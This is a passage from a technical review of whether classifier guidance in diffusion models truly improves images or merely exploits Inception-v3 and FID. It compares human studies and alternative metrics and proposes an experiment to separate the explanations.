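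Their remedy adds a second feature network that keeps learning, throughout training, features that differ between real and generated images. The generator is trained to remove those differences, much as in a GAN. For JiT-B, they added this network to FD-loss training on Inception-v3, SigLIP2 and MAE, and evaluated the results with the other three of Yang and colleagues' six networks. The average ratio over those three was 6.03, compared with 8.45 for FD-loss alone, and FID was 0.79, compared with 1.00.

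The added network worked best when it started as a copy of Inception-v3. Using a frozen copy instead made all the results worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the problem is the fixed feature space rather than Inception-v3 itself. If they are right, FID-like scores from a newer network would have the same problem, at least once people start optimising for them.

In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) optimized for FID with even less freedom. They kept the weights of MAR-B, a generator that fills in an image patch by patch, fixed and trained a second network to choose only the order of the patches. The second network's reward for each finished image was positive if adding that image to the generated set would lower FID. They did not pass gradients through Inception-v3.

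| MAR-B | FID | Inception score | Ratio over five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.09 | 181 | 13.69 |
| Learned order | 2.78 | 207 | 13.28 |
| Learned order, with 32 patches removed and redrawn | 2.70 | 213 | 12.47 |

The learned order lowered FID by 32 per cent but the ratio over the other five networks by only 3 per cent. Erbach and colleagues point out that the ratio did improve, so the gain isn't purely an artefact of the reward. But the gap between 32 and 3 per cent suggests that much of the drop in FID was specific to Inception-v3. Unlike FD-loss on JiT, the method didn't worsen the scores from the other networks on average, perhaps because the frozen generator could only produce the kinds of image it had already learned to make.

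### What guidance does not have

All of these methods had information about the metric that classifier guidance lacks.

| Method | What it adjusts | What it takes from Inception-v3 | What it knows about real images' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues' noise for FID | Every pixel of each image | Gradient | Features of single photographs |
| Chen's noise; *MIND*'s copies | Every pixel of each image | Gradient | Mean and covariance |
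| FD-loss on Inception-v3 | The generator's weights | Gradient | Mean and covariance |
| Gao and colleagues' pattern | One pattern for all images | Gradient | Mean and covariance |
| Erbach and colleagues | The order of generation | Features of finished images | Mean and covariance |
| Classifier guidance | Each image during sampling | Nothing | Nothing |

The experiments show that FID can be exploited, but they don't show that guidance exploits it. Choosing the guidance strength by FID adjusts only one number, whereas Erbach and colleagues' network made hundreds of choices for each image. Without Inception-v3's gradients or the real images' statistics, guidance cannot directly target changes that lower FID. It could make them only by accident, through a guiding classifier that shares Inception-v3's weaknesses.

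Gao and colleagues made their pattern with all the information needed to exploit FID, and it lowered FID by 0.75. Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance lowered it by 6.35 without any of that information. The 0.75 is not a strict limit on what exploiting FID could achieve, because guidance can add a different pattern to each image and started from a worse model with more room to improve. Still, the much smaller gain from a deliberate attempt of this kind makes it harder to believe that guidance gained so much by exploiting FID accidentally.

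Another test by Alfarra and colleagues suggests how a generator restricts such attacks. They tried to raise FID by changing the random numbers that StyleGAN2 turns into faces, rather than the pixels of the faces. FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68, and the faces acquired visible artefacts. Changing pixels directly had raised FID by thousands without any visible effect. A diffusion model restricts guidance less than this, since guidance also alters the noisy pixels themselves, but later denoising steps still process whatever guidance adds.

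Training on a network's features mostly lowered the distance measured with that network, just as Dinh and colleagues' guided images scored far better on the guiding classifier than on its twin. In both cases, scores were most inflated when measured with the network that supplied the gradient. In guidance, the guiding classifier supplies the gradient and Inception-v3 does not. But training on ConvNeXt-v2's features also lowered FID, so scores from a network trained on the same labels can improve even when that network supplies no gradient.

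Chen tested whether guidance exploits one of these weaknesses. For six ImageNet classes, Chen generated 500 images per class with DiT-XL/2 and classifier-free guidance at w = 0, 1, 3 and 7, then compared them with real photographs. Across the six classes combined, FID and ZID were both lowest at w = 1. If guidance had lowered FID only by matching the mean and covariance, as the optimised noise did, ZID should not have improved as well. In every class, ZID also indicated that the images were too spread out without guidance and too similar at w = 1 and above. However, both measures use Inception-v3's features, so a hidden pattern that changed those features would have affected both.

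## Do other networks and human judges see the gain?

A better check needs evaluators that don't use Inception-v3's features, either people or networks that were trained on something other than the ImageNet labels. These evaluators can test whether people prefer a guided image to an unguided one, or whether a set of guided images is closer to the distribution of real photographs, including its variety. The answers can differ, because someone who looks at one image of a corgi can't tell that the other 49 in the set show the same pose.

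### Guiding with CLIP and scoring with CLIP

The nearest thing to a direct test dates from 2021 and used captions instead of ImageNet classes. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained a text-to-image diffusion model and guided it in two ways. The first was classifier-free guidance, with an empty caption in place of the blank label. The second used CLIP in place of a classifier. CLIP turns an image x and a caption c into two lists of numbers, f(x) and g(c), and learns to give matching pairs a high dot product. CLIP guidance therefore shifts the mean of each denoising step by

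wΣ ∇( f(x) · g(c) )

Like Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, the guiding CLIP model was trained on noisy images. Nichol and colleagues used CLIP score to measure how well the finished images matched their captions. CLIP score is the average of the same dot product, computed with the public CLIP model.

CLIP guidance raised CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did at a similar FID. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model", so they had people compare pairs of images. Raters chose the more photorealistic image or, in a separate test, the one that fitted the caption better. A tie counted as half a win for each image.

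The table gives the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which only differences matter. The percentages convert each difference into an expected share of wins against unguided images. Each method ran at the strength that raters had liked best in an earlier round. (GLIDE's scale for classifier-free guidance starts at 1, so its 3.0 is w = 2 here.)

| Guidance | Photorealism | Wins over unguided | Fit to caption | Wins over unguided |
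|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | – | −106.2 | – |
| CLIP, w = 2 | −73.2 | 52% | 29.3 | 69% |
| Classifier-free, w = 2 | 82.7 | 73% | 110.9 | 78% |

Raters preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance for both photorealism and caption fit, although CLIP guidance got the better CLIP score. They still thought that CLIP guidance made images fit their captions much better than no guidance did, while photorealism hardly changed. The rise in CLIP score therefore reflected a real improvement in fit, but the score ranked the two methods in the wrong order. We can't tell from the votes whether hidden patterns caused this error, because visible features that raise CLIP score and that people dislike would produce the same result.

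Scoring CLIP-guided images with CLIP is closer to exploitation than scoring classifier-guided images with Inception-v3. CLIP guidance follows the gradient of the quantity that CLIP score averages, whereas classifier guidance never follows the gradient of FID. The guiding CLIP model and the public one also had the same training objective, and about half of the guiding model's data came from the dataset used to train the public model. Dhariwal and Nichol's guiding classifier has a similar connection to Inception-v3 through the ImageNet labels, but those two models differ more in architecture than the two CLIP models do. Inception score is more like CLIP score than FID is, since it rises with a classifier's confidence in one class.

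CLIP guidance raised the public CLIP model's score more than human judgments supported, but it gave no matching advantage on Inception-v3, a network with different training. When Nichol and colleagues plotted FID against Inception score, and precision against recall, classifier-free guidance gave the better tradeoff almost throughout. This is some evidence that guidance inflates scores mostly on networks closely related to the guiding one, but it doesn't show how closely the guiding classifier and Inception-v3 are related.

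### What people prefer and what FID prefers

GLIDE also found that raters liked classifier-free guidance best at w = 2, while FID against COCO photographs was lowest at w = 0.5. As guidance increased from 0.5 to 2, people found the images better but FID got worse. FID on COCO depends heavily on composition, so some of the rise in FID may reflect simpler scenes and some a loss of variety.

In a separate round of votes, Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with a version that had less than a tenth as many parameters. The preference for guided images was strong enough to make up for the smaller model's size.

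| Model | w | Photorealism | Fit to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | 0 | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million parameters | 3 | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 0 | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 2 | 133.0 | 140.5 |

The small guided model's photorealism rating implies that it would win about 57 per cent of comparisons with the large unguided one. So people see a large gain from classifier-free guidance in text-to-image models. But the raters did not judge variety, and these models had no separate classifier whose weaknesses guidance could exploit.

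### Real or fake?

The raters in GLIDE compared generated images with one another, and Kawar and colleagues' raters compared two kinds of guided image. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, instead tested generated images against real photographs. They covered 41 models on four image sets and recruited 1,036 paid participants, who gave more than 207,000 answers. The procedure was the same for every model:

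1. Show a participant one image at a time, half of them photographs from the training set and half from the model.
2. Ask whether each image is real or fake, with no time limit, and then reveal the answer.
3. After 40 practice images, record the answers to 200 more.
4. Average the share of wrong answers over at least 25 participants.

This *human error rate* is 50 per cent if people can't tell the model's images from photographs. It measures realism and ignores variety.

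Outside CIFAR-10, FID did not correlate strongly with how often generated images fooled people. On ImageNet, people found diffusion models' images the most realistic, but FID often ranked GANs higher. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had an FID of 2.91 and fooled people 15.3 per cent of the time, while Dhariwal and Nichol's unguided diffusion model had a worse FID, 11.84, but fooled them 26.6 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues' later study of human preferences found a similar mismatch.

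Stein and colleagues tested the images that Dhariwal and Nichol released, made with and without classifier guidance. This is the most direct human evidence on the original gain, although the study was not designed to test guidance. The table also includes DiT-XL/2 at two strengths of classifier-free guidance. The FIDs of Dhariwal and Nichol's images are about a point higher than the published ones, perhaps partly because Stein and colleagues resized the photographs differently.

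| Model, ImageNet 256 × 256 | w | Human error rate | FID | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol, unguided | 0 | 26.6% | 11.84 | 203 | 0.85 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, classifier guidance | 1 | 24.8% | 5.58 | 123 | 0.84 |
| DiT-XL/2, classifier-free | 0.5 | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 | 0.84 |
| DiT-XL/2, classifier-free | 3 | 33.0% | 17.24 | 99 | 0.60 |

Classifier guidance more than halved FID, but people found the guided images no harder to tell from photographs. Their error rate fell by 1.8 points with guidance, which may be chance because the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. Guidance is unlikely to have raised the error rate by more than about 2 points, whereas the unguided model's error rate was 11 points higher than StyleGAN-XL's.

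This counts against the idea that FID fell mainly because each picture became more convincing. But it doesn't show that guidance lowered FID by exploiting Inception-v3, because the DINOv2 distance also fell, by 39 per cent. DINOv2 was trained without the ImageNet labels, so a pattern that only ImageNet classifiers respond to can't easily explain that drop.

The two results may both hold because participants judged whether an image looked real, not whether it showed the right class. If the model produces a convincing beagle when asked for a corgi, or too many cluttered pictures of some class, each image can pass as a photograph while the set has the wrong contents. Guidance could correct such errors and bring the set closer to ImageNet without making any image more realistic. That fits the class-typical explanation better than the fidelity explanation. But each model had only 25 participants,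 and different people judged the guided and unguided images, so this comparison is weak evidence until it is repeated.

For DiT-XL/2, stronger guidance had the opposite effect. Participants' error rate rose by 4.4 points, about twice the standard error of that change, while FID became six times as high and the DINOv2 distance rose by 25 per cent. The images became more realistic on average, but the set as a whole moved away from the real distribution. Most of the rise in errors came from participants mistaking real photographs for fakes, which they did 32.9 per cent of the time, up from 26.6. Stein and colleagues found that people generally trust photographs less when the fakes among them are better. Errors on the generated images alone rose only from 30.7 to 33.0 per cent, which could be chance.

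### The case for DINOv2 features

Stein and colleagues conclude that FID's main fault is Inception-v3 rather than the Fréchet formula. They computed the same distance using features from other networks, and several of these versions agreed much better with human judgments. They recommend using a large version of DINOv2. To see which parts of an image mattered, they made heatmaps like those of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. The heatmaps for Inception-v3 concentrated on the object associated with its top class, even for ImageNet photographs. Those for DINOv2 covered the structure of the whole image while still picking out the main objects.

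They also checked whether FID ranked diffusion models low because those models lacked variety. They measured variety within each class using the *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. Most diffusion models came much closer than GigaGAN to the variety of the real images, yet GigaGAN had a better FID than several of them. A lack of variety therefore doesn't explain the mismatch between FID and human judgments.

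Projected GAN, whose discriminator uses a pretrained network's features, had the worst DINOv2 distance on both bedrooms and faces. People also spotted its images easily, with error rates of 14 and 12 per cent.

The two distances differ most on strong guidance. Among the 11 ImageNet models, DiT-XL/2 at w = 3 ranked last by FID but second by the DINOv2 distance. This result, like Karras and colleagues' best guidance strengths, is the opposite of what we would expect if guidance mainly exploited Inception-v3.

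DINOv2's more favourable scores are not clearly an advantage, however, because this distance emphasises fidelity more than diversity, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that stronger guidance of Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered both recall and the Vendi score, two measures of variety that don't use FID. A set of generated images can therefore have a good DINOv2 distance and still lack much of the variety of real images.

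### A distance based on CLIP

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the network and the formula. Their measure, CMMD, uses CLIP's image features and compares the similarities between pairs of images. If x and x′ are the features of two real images, and y and y′ those of two generated ones, then

CMMD = 1,000 × ( E k(x,x′) + E k(y,y′) − 2 E k(x,y) )

where k(a,b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / 200 ). The similarity k is 1 for identical features and gets smaller as they move apart. If both sets come from the same distribution, a real and a generated image are on average as similar as two images from one set, so the terms cancel. CMMD does not treat the features as Gaussian, and its average doesn't depend on the number of images.

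To test it, Jayasumana and colleagues used Muse, a text-to-image model that fills in a picture over several rounds. They compared images from the full process with images from a shortened one. Three raters judged each pair of images for 1,633 prompts. In a second test, they encoded the finished images as grids of codes and replaced about 20 per cent of the codes at random, which visibly damaged the pictures.

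| Muse images | FID | CMMD | Preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full process | 21.40 | 0.721 | 92.5% |
| Cut short | 18.42 | 0.951 | 6.9% |
| Full process, damaged codes | 18.02 | 1.190 | – |

FID improved in both cases where the images got worse, even though neither involved following a classifier's gradient. A three-point drop in FID on COCO is therefore weak evidence of better images. But the result doesn't carry over directly to guidance on ImageNet, because the reference set and kinds of damage differ, and the main experiments don't vary the guidance strength.

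CMMD is also a poor test of whether guidance has narrowed the set of images. CLIP features usually have length 1, in which case no two images are more than 2 apart, k stays between 0.98 and 1, and the formula comes very close to ten times the squared distance between the two sets' average features. CMMD can therefore show that typical images look wrong, but it detects lost variety only as far as the loss shifts the average.

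Later work has found limits to these features too. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated X-rays and other medical scans, says CLIP lacks the specialised knowledge needed to judge anatomy and disease. Gao and colleagues' argument about Fréchet hacking applies to any fixed set of features that people optimise for. DINOv2 and CLIP are useful checks on guidance partly because guidance doesn't optimise for their features.

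### Training a classifier on generated images

Another check is to train a classifier on generated images and test it on photographs, the reverse of the usual procedure, which runs a classifier trained on photographs over generated images. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, and measured its accuracy on the real validation set. That accuracy is the *classification accuracy score*.

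The score falls when generated images lose diversity, because the classifier trained on them is tested on real photographs, which are more varied. A classifier trained only on corgis standing side-on on a lawn will often miss a corgi that is partly hidden behind a sofa. Hidden class patterns in the generated images wouldn't raise the score unless they also occur in real photographs, because the classifier would learn to rely on a cue that the test images lack.

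Ravuri and Vinyals varied truncation in BigGAN-deep, where a lower limit gives cleaner but less varied images, and showed that this score can diverge sharply from the others.

| Training images, 256 × 256 | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation 0.2 | 5.1% | 339 | 20.75 |
| Truncation 0.5 | 15.7% | 316 | 14.37 |
| Truncation 1.0 | 39.1% | 215 | 7.42 |
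| Truncation 1.5 | 42.7% | 109 | 11.78 |
| Truncation 2.0 | 41.0% | 50 | 28.67 |
| Real training photographs | 73.1% | 332 | 2.47 |

The classifier learned almost nothing from the set with the highest Inception score, which was above that of real photographs. FID was a better guide because it penalised the strongest truncation, but the setting with the best FID was not the most useful for training. FID can also penalise small changes far too heavily. Ravuri and Vinyals compressed real photographs with an autoencoder and restored them, and the results looked nearly identical to the originals. FID rose from 2.47 to 8.69, worse than BigGAN-deep's 7.42, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 73.1 to 69.9 per cent.

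The classification accuracy score can also fail to detect bad images. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that mixed perfect images with pure noise could still score well, because the noise need not stop the classifier from learning the real classes. A high score is evidence that the images are usefully varied and correctly labelled, but not that every image is convincing.

Strong guidance has much the same effect as truncation, but a little guidance helps. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, adapted the text-to-image model Imagen to ImageNet and tried classifier-free guidance at strengths from w = 0 to w = 4. For the 64 × 64 model, FID and the classification accuracy score were both best at w = 0.25. Higher strengths kept improving the Inception score but lowered accuracy.

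That agreement is good evidence that weak guidance can bring a set of generated images closer to real photographs in a way that doesn't depend on Inception-v3's features. But the agreement doesn't require the pictures to be more realistic. If the unguided model sometimes draws a beagle for "corgi", the classifier trains on a wrong label. Guidance that corrects the breed will raise the classifier's accuracy even if the dog looks no more real. Such corrections could also explain why guidance improved the DINOv2 distance of Dhariwal and Nichol's model but not its human error rate.

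Later work mostly confirms that strong guidance makes generated images less useful as training data. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) generated extra training images for 90 ImageNet classes at guidance scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 (w = 1, 3, 6 and 9). Accuracy was highest at w = 1. For the classes with the fewest real photographs, it was almost ten points higher than at w = 9. The comparison had no unguided images, so it shows only that weaker guidance was better within that range. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) summarises earlier studies of Stable Diffusion that also favoured reduced guidance.

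*Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* (2025) is one of the few comparisons that use a separate guiding classifier. It trained five kinds of classifier on 30,000 synthetic ultrasound scans, generated with or without classifier guidance. Without it, four did better by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, and the fifth did 2.7 points worse. The researchers suspect that their guiding classifier was too poorly trained to help. The result shows that a classifier's gradient can make images less useful, but it is weak evidence about a good guiding classifier on ImageNet.

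### Networks that predict human preferences

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers train networks to predict them. The network scores each image for a given prompt, and training adjusts it until it usually gives the higher score to the image that people chose. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are widely used examples. They are trained on people's choices instead of ImageNet classes, which makes them appealing for checking guidance, but they have their own bias.

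*Guidance Matters* (2026) found that HPSv2 strongly favours high guidance strengths, even after the images have started to deteriorate. One cause seems to be colour saturation. When the researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs from COCO, ImageReward's score rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. Strong guidance also makes pictures more saturated, as Jin and colleagues observed, so it can raise a preference score without improving what the picture shows.

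More vivid colours may therefore explain part of the rise in ImageReward that *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* found with stronger guidance, even as FID on COCO got worse. GLIDE's votes are better evidence that people prefer fairly strong guidance, because people cast them.

Anyone can see saturation, so the bias is closer to the class-typical explanation, in which a metric scores a visible property too highly, than to a hidden pattern. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) describes a similar fault in preference networks, which can give lower scores to good images that contain details the prompt doesn't mention. If guidance removes such details, this fault would also raise its scores, but the paper doesn't test guidance strength.

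The accuracy of these networks also depends on the images. According to *HPSv3* (2025), HPSv2 predicted people's choices 83.3 per cent of the time on the test set made for it but only 65.3 per cent on a newer and broader one, where guessing would give 50. The paper's own network, HPSv3, reached 76.9 per cent on the newer set, which its developers also built. The networks' scores do not always agree, either. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) chose the starting noise of a diffusion model to raise one preference score and then checked the others. Gains on HPSv2 and PickScore carried over to the other scores more often than gains on ImageReward did. A rise in a single preference score is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the images.

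Developers have begun to correct for the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a preference network on about five million pairs of votes covering more than 100 models. During training, the researchers randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation so that the network would rely less on them. When they used its score to train an image generator, they added a separate penalty for exploiting the score. Some of the preference for vivid colours may come from the voters. If so, a network that ignores saturation predicts their votes slightly less well but evaluates guidance more fairly. It still scores one image at a time, so it can't measure the variety lost to guidance.

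## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence on guidance comes from studies that set out to test something else. For example, Stein and colleagues had people judge guided and unguided images, but did not include a robust guide or images chosen by selection alone. The experiment proposed below is meant to fill such gaps. It would generate images from one diffusion model in six ways and score every set by the same methods. The predictions are inferences from the three explanations, not results.

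### Six sets of images

Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional model at 256 × 256 is the natural choice, because the disputed gain is theirs and an unguided FID of 10.94 leaves plenty of room for improvement. The sampler and the number of images per class stay fixed, and only the following changes:

1. **No guidance.** This is the baseline.
2. **Ordinary guide.** Dhariwal and Nichol's own classifier, trained on noisy images, steers sampling.
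3. **Robust guide.** A classifier with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples, takes its place.
4. **Inception guide.** Inception-v3 itself supplies the gradient. It was trained on clean photographs, so at each step it gets the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image.
5. **Classifier-free guidance.** This is Ho and Salimans's rule, with Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional model supplying the second prediction.
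6. **Selection.** A classifier picks from finished, unguided images and never alters a pixel.

The Inception guide is a positive control, a case where exploitation should occur. If the tests can't distinguish its images from real improvements, their failure to find exploitation by the ordinary guide is weak evidence that there is none. But raising Inception-v3's class probability might raise the Inception score without lowering FID. In that case, a second control should follow the gradient of FID itself, which earlier attacks have shown to work.

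### Selection without a gradient

Rejection sampling can do the selection exactly. The experimenter generates an unguided image, computes p(c|x) with the ordinary guide at a noise level of zero, and keeps the image with probability p(c|x)ʷ. The kept images follow the density p(x|c) p(c|x)ʷ, which guidance only approximates. In the earlier example of clear, cluttered and odd images, this keeps 69 per cent at w = 1 and 37 per cent at w = 4, so the extra compute is manageable.

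If the ordinary guide reaches a lower FID than selection at the same recall, reweighting by that classifier can't explain the difference. But the difference doesn't have to be adversarial, because guidance can also produce good images that the unguided model rarely makes.

In *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019) used an ImageNet classifier to filter pictures from a model that generates compressed codes and decodes them into images. They scored each picture by the classifier's probability for the right class and rejected low-scoring ones. FID fell from roughly 30 to roughly 10, and the Inception score improved too. Selection thus cut FID by two thirds without using a gradient, compared with 58 per cent for Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance. But VQ-VAE-2 started from a much worse FID, and the selecting classifier used the same labels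 as Inception-v3, so the drop doesn't show that the kept pictures were more convincing.

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, applied a stricter form of selection to SiT-XL. For each image, they generated up to 256 candidates and kept the one that a classifier using CLIP or DINOv2 features scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception score and precision rose and recall fell, and beyond a certain point FID got worse. Strong guidance has the same effects, but selection produces them without a classifier's gradient, so they aren't evidence that such a gradient has altered the image.

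Ma and colleagues also backpropagated the classifier's gradient through the whole sampler to adjust the starting noise. This did not work significantly better than a search without gradients. Their gradient could only change which image the model produced, whereas classifier guidance adds its gradient directly to the noisy pixels.

Selecting images by a score can still exploit that score. With the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev, selecting images with a network that predicts aesthetic ratings raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting by CLIP score raised the CLIP score to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. The experiment therefore needs to test the selected images with evaluators that were not used to select them.

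A small test in Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, supports keeping these roles apart. The test used gradient guidance with an unconditional ImageNet model and selected the best of eight candidates. When the same classifier guided and selected, accuracy measured by a third classifier was 35.8 per cent and FID was 155.7. When a different classifier selected, accuracy was 49.2 per cent and FID was 127.8. The test covered only two classes, and some of the improvement may have come from the second classifier being better, since the guiding and selecting classifiers took images of different sizes.

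Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, found a use for a classifier that falls between selection and ordinary guidance:

1. Partway through sampling, estimate the finished image and run an ImageNet classifier on it.
2. If the probability of the wanted class is below a threshold, find the most probable wrong class.
3. Extrapolate from the diffusion model's prediction for the wrong class through its prediction for the wanted one, with a greater strength the less confident the classifier is.

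For the diffusion model EDM2-S, this lowered the DINOv2 distance from 68.29 to 40.71, or to 36.93 when limited to the later steps. In the limited version, the classifier ran only once per image and supplied only a class and a strength, which can hardly encode a pattern of pixels. But the prediction for the wrong class came from a smaller and less trained model, which improves results by itself, as in autoguidance. When an equally good model made that prediction, the distance was 47.79. Shenoy and colleagues report no FID for ImageNet, so this gain can't be compared with the one from classifier guidance.

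### Scoring every set

Each set gets an FID, an Inception score and Fréchet distances in several other feature spaces. The ConvNeXt-v2 distance can show whether a gain is specific to Inception-v3 or common to ImageNet classifiers. The DINOv2, MAE and CLIP distances can show whether it extends to networks trained without the ImageNet labels. Alfarra and colleagues' robust version of Inception would also be useful.

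The next test is to disturb the images slightly with noise, blur or JPEG compression and compute FID again. An adversarial pattern depends on the combined effect of many small pixel changes, so a slight disturbance should weaken it while leaving visible features such as a corgi's ears intact. The reference photographs need the same treatment because the disturbance itself can otherwise change FID, as Shenoy and colleagues found when they compressed 42,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared them with bird photographs stored as JPEG files.

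| JPEG quality | Uncompressed | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 13.29 | 12.87 | 10.57 | 6.48 | 6.47 | 6.52 |
| DINOv2 distance | 401.5 | 399.2 | 397.0 | 397.3 | 397.6 | 398.0 |

Compression halved FID even though it discarded detail, because it gave the generated images the same slight damage as the photographs. Blur can instead raise FID, which rose from about 2 to about 10 when Razavi and colleagues passed real photographs through VQ-VAE-2's encoder and decoder, blurring them slightly.

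A suitable blur would be the weakest one that removes most of the gain from exploitation in the images made with the Inception guide. If the ordinary guide's gain also disappears under that blur, that is strong evidence of a fragile pattern. If the gain survives, that is weaker evidence against exploitation, because a pattern that transfers between networks may also be sturdier than one that doesn't.

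For the human comparison, experimenters should tune w in each guided or selected set until recall matches that of the ordinary guide at w = 1. They should compute recall from DINOv2's features, since a hidden pattern could distort recall computed with Inception-v3. Raters then see pairs of images without knowing how either was made, and judge separately which looks more like a real photograph and which shows the named class more clearly. Kawar and colleagues' survey combined these two questions.

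The unguided set has more variety than the others, and its recall can't be matched to theirs. Comparing it with the ordinary guide measures the whole change in realism. The comparison between selection and the ordinary guide measures what the gradient adds at equal variety. With 1,000 different pairs, each judged once, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 55 to 45 split would be unlikely to arise by chance.

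### Sample size and resizing

FID falls as the number of images grows, even when the generator stays the same. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured this for StyleGAN2, using equal numbers of real and generated images.

| Images of each kind | FID, faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 | 5.30 | 8.25 |

Scoring one set with 10,000 images and another with 50,000 could create a false gain of 36 per cent on faces. Repeating an evaluation with new random seeds changed the face scores by only about 0.04. The selection set is most at risk of having too few images, because selection discards some. It needs 50,000 distinct accepted images.

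Using equal numbers of images doesn't fully solve the problem, because FID's bias also depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth (2020) proposed computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. When plotted against 1/N, where N is the number of images, the three face scores lie close to a straight line that reaches about 4.6 at 1/N = 0. The experiment should report this extrapolated FID alongside the usual one for every set.

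Software can matter as much as sample size. The same StyleGAN2 faces scored 5.30 with the official Inception-v3 weights and 3.69 with those supplied with PyTorch.

Resizing also matters, because Inception-v3 takes 299 × 299 pixel images. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) explains that shrinking a picture properly requires blurring it first, with a wider blur for more shrinking. Common FID programs used a blur of fixed width, which left jagged edges and false texture that changed Inception-v3's features. The paper recommends a bicubic filter that widens with the amount of shrinking.

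The generated images are only enlarged here, from 256 to 299 pixels, so this fault mostly affects the reference photographs, which must first be shrunk to 256. Resizing also mixes neighbouring pixels, so any adversarial pattern that affects FID does so despite this mild disturbance. Running the evaluation with two different enlarging filters would show whether the gain depends on the exact pixel values.

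### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows the result to expect if that explanation accounts for most of the gain. Comparisons are with the unguided set unless noted otherwise.

| Set | Adversarial artefact | Real fidelity bought with diversity | Metrics reward class-typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guide | FID falls, mainly with ImageNet classifiers; the gain shrinks after slight blur; people see no improvement | Distances fall in all feature spaces; the gain survives blur; images look more real | FID falls, most with ImageNet classifiers; the gain survives blur; the class is clearer but images look no more real |
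| Robust guide | Smaller FID gain than with the ordinary guide | Similar or larger FID gain; images look more real | Similar or larger FID gain; images look no more real |
| Inception guide | Same pattern of results as the ordinary guide, but stronger | Fails the blur and held-out tests that the ordinary guide passes | Fails the blur test that the ordinary guide passes |
| Classifier-free guidance | Little FID gain | FID gain similar to the ordinary guide's; images look more real | FID gain similar to the ordinary guide's; images look no more real |
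| Selection | Little FID gain | Much of the ordinary guide's FID gain; kept images look more real | Much of the ordinary guide's FID gain; kept images look no more real |

The robust guide is the least decisive of these, because its gradients also transfer well to other networks. On other models, classifier-free guidance is already known to lower FID about as much as classifier guidance does. Repeating the comparison on this model would remove differences in training.

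Selection best separates the adversarial explanation from the other two, and the question about realism best separates those two from each other. The improvement may well have more than one cause. Suppose selection lowered FID from 10.94 to 6.00, and the ordinary guide lowered it to 4.59 at the same recall. Reweighting could then account for 4.94 points of the 6.35-point improvement, or 78 per cent. The blur test and the held-out networks would help determine whether the other 1.41 points came from hidden patterns or visible changes.

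### The transfer ratio

A single number can summarise how much of an FID gain appears elsewhere. Define the *transfer ratio* as

relative gain under a held-out evaluator / relative gain in FID

A relative gain is the fall in a distance divided by its starting value. The ratio of the held-out distance's relative gain to FID's is 1 if both distances halve, and 0 if FID halves and the held-out distance doesn't change.

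Three known cases show what exploitation looks like. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reweighted finished face images, FID fell by 66.4 per cent and the CLIP distance by 4.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.3/66.4 = 0.06. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on Inception-v3's features, its distance relative to that of validation photographs fell by 76 per cent under Inception-v3 (from 1.98 to 0.48) and by 10 per cent under CLIP (from 23.30 to 21.07), a ratio of 0.13. For the compressed bird images at 80 per cent quality, FID fell by 51 per cent and the DINOv2 distance by 1 per cent, a ratio of 0.02.

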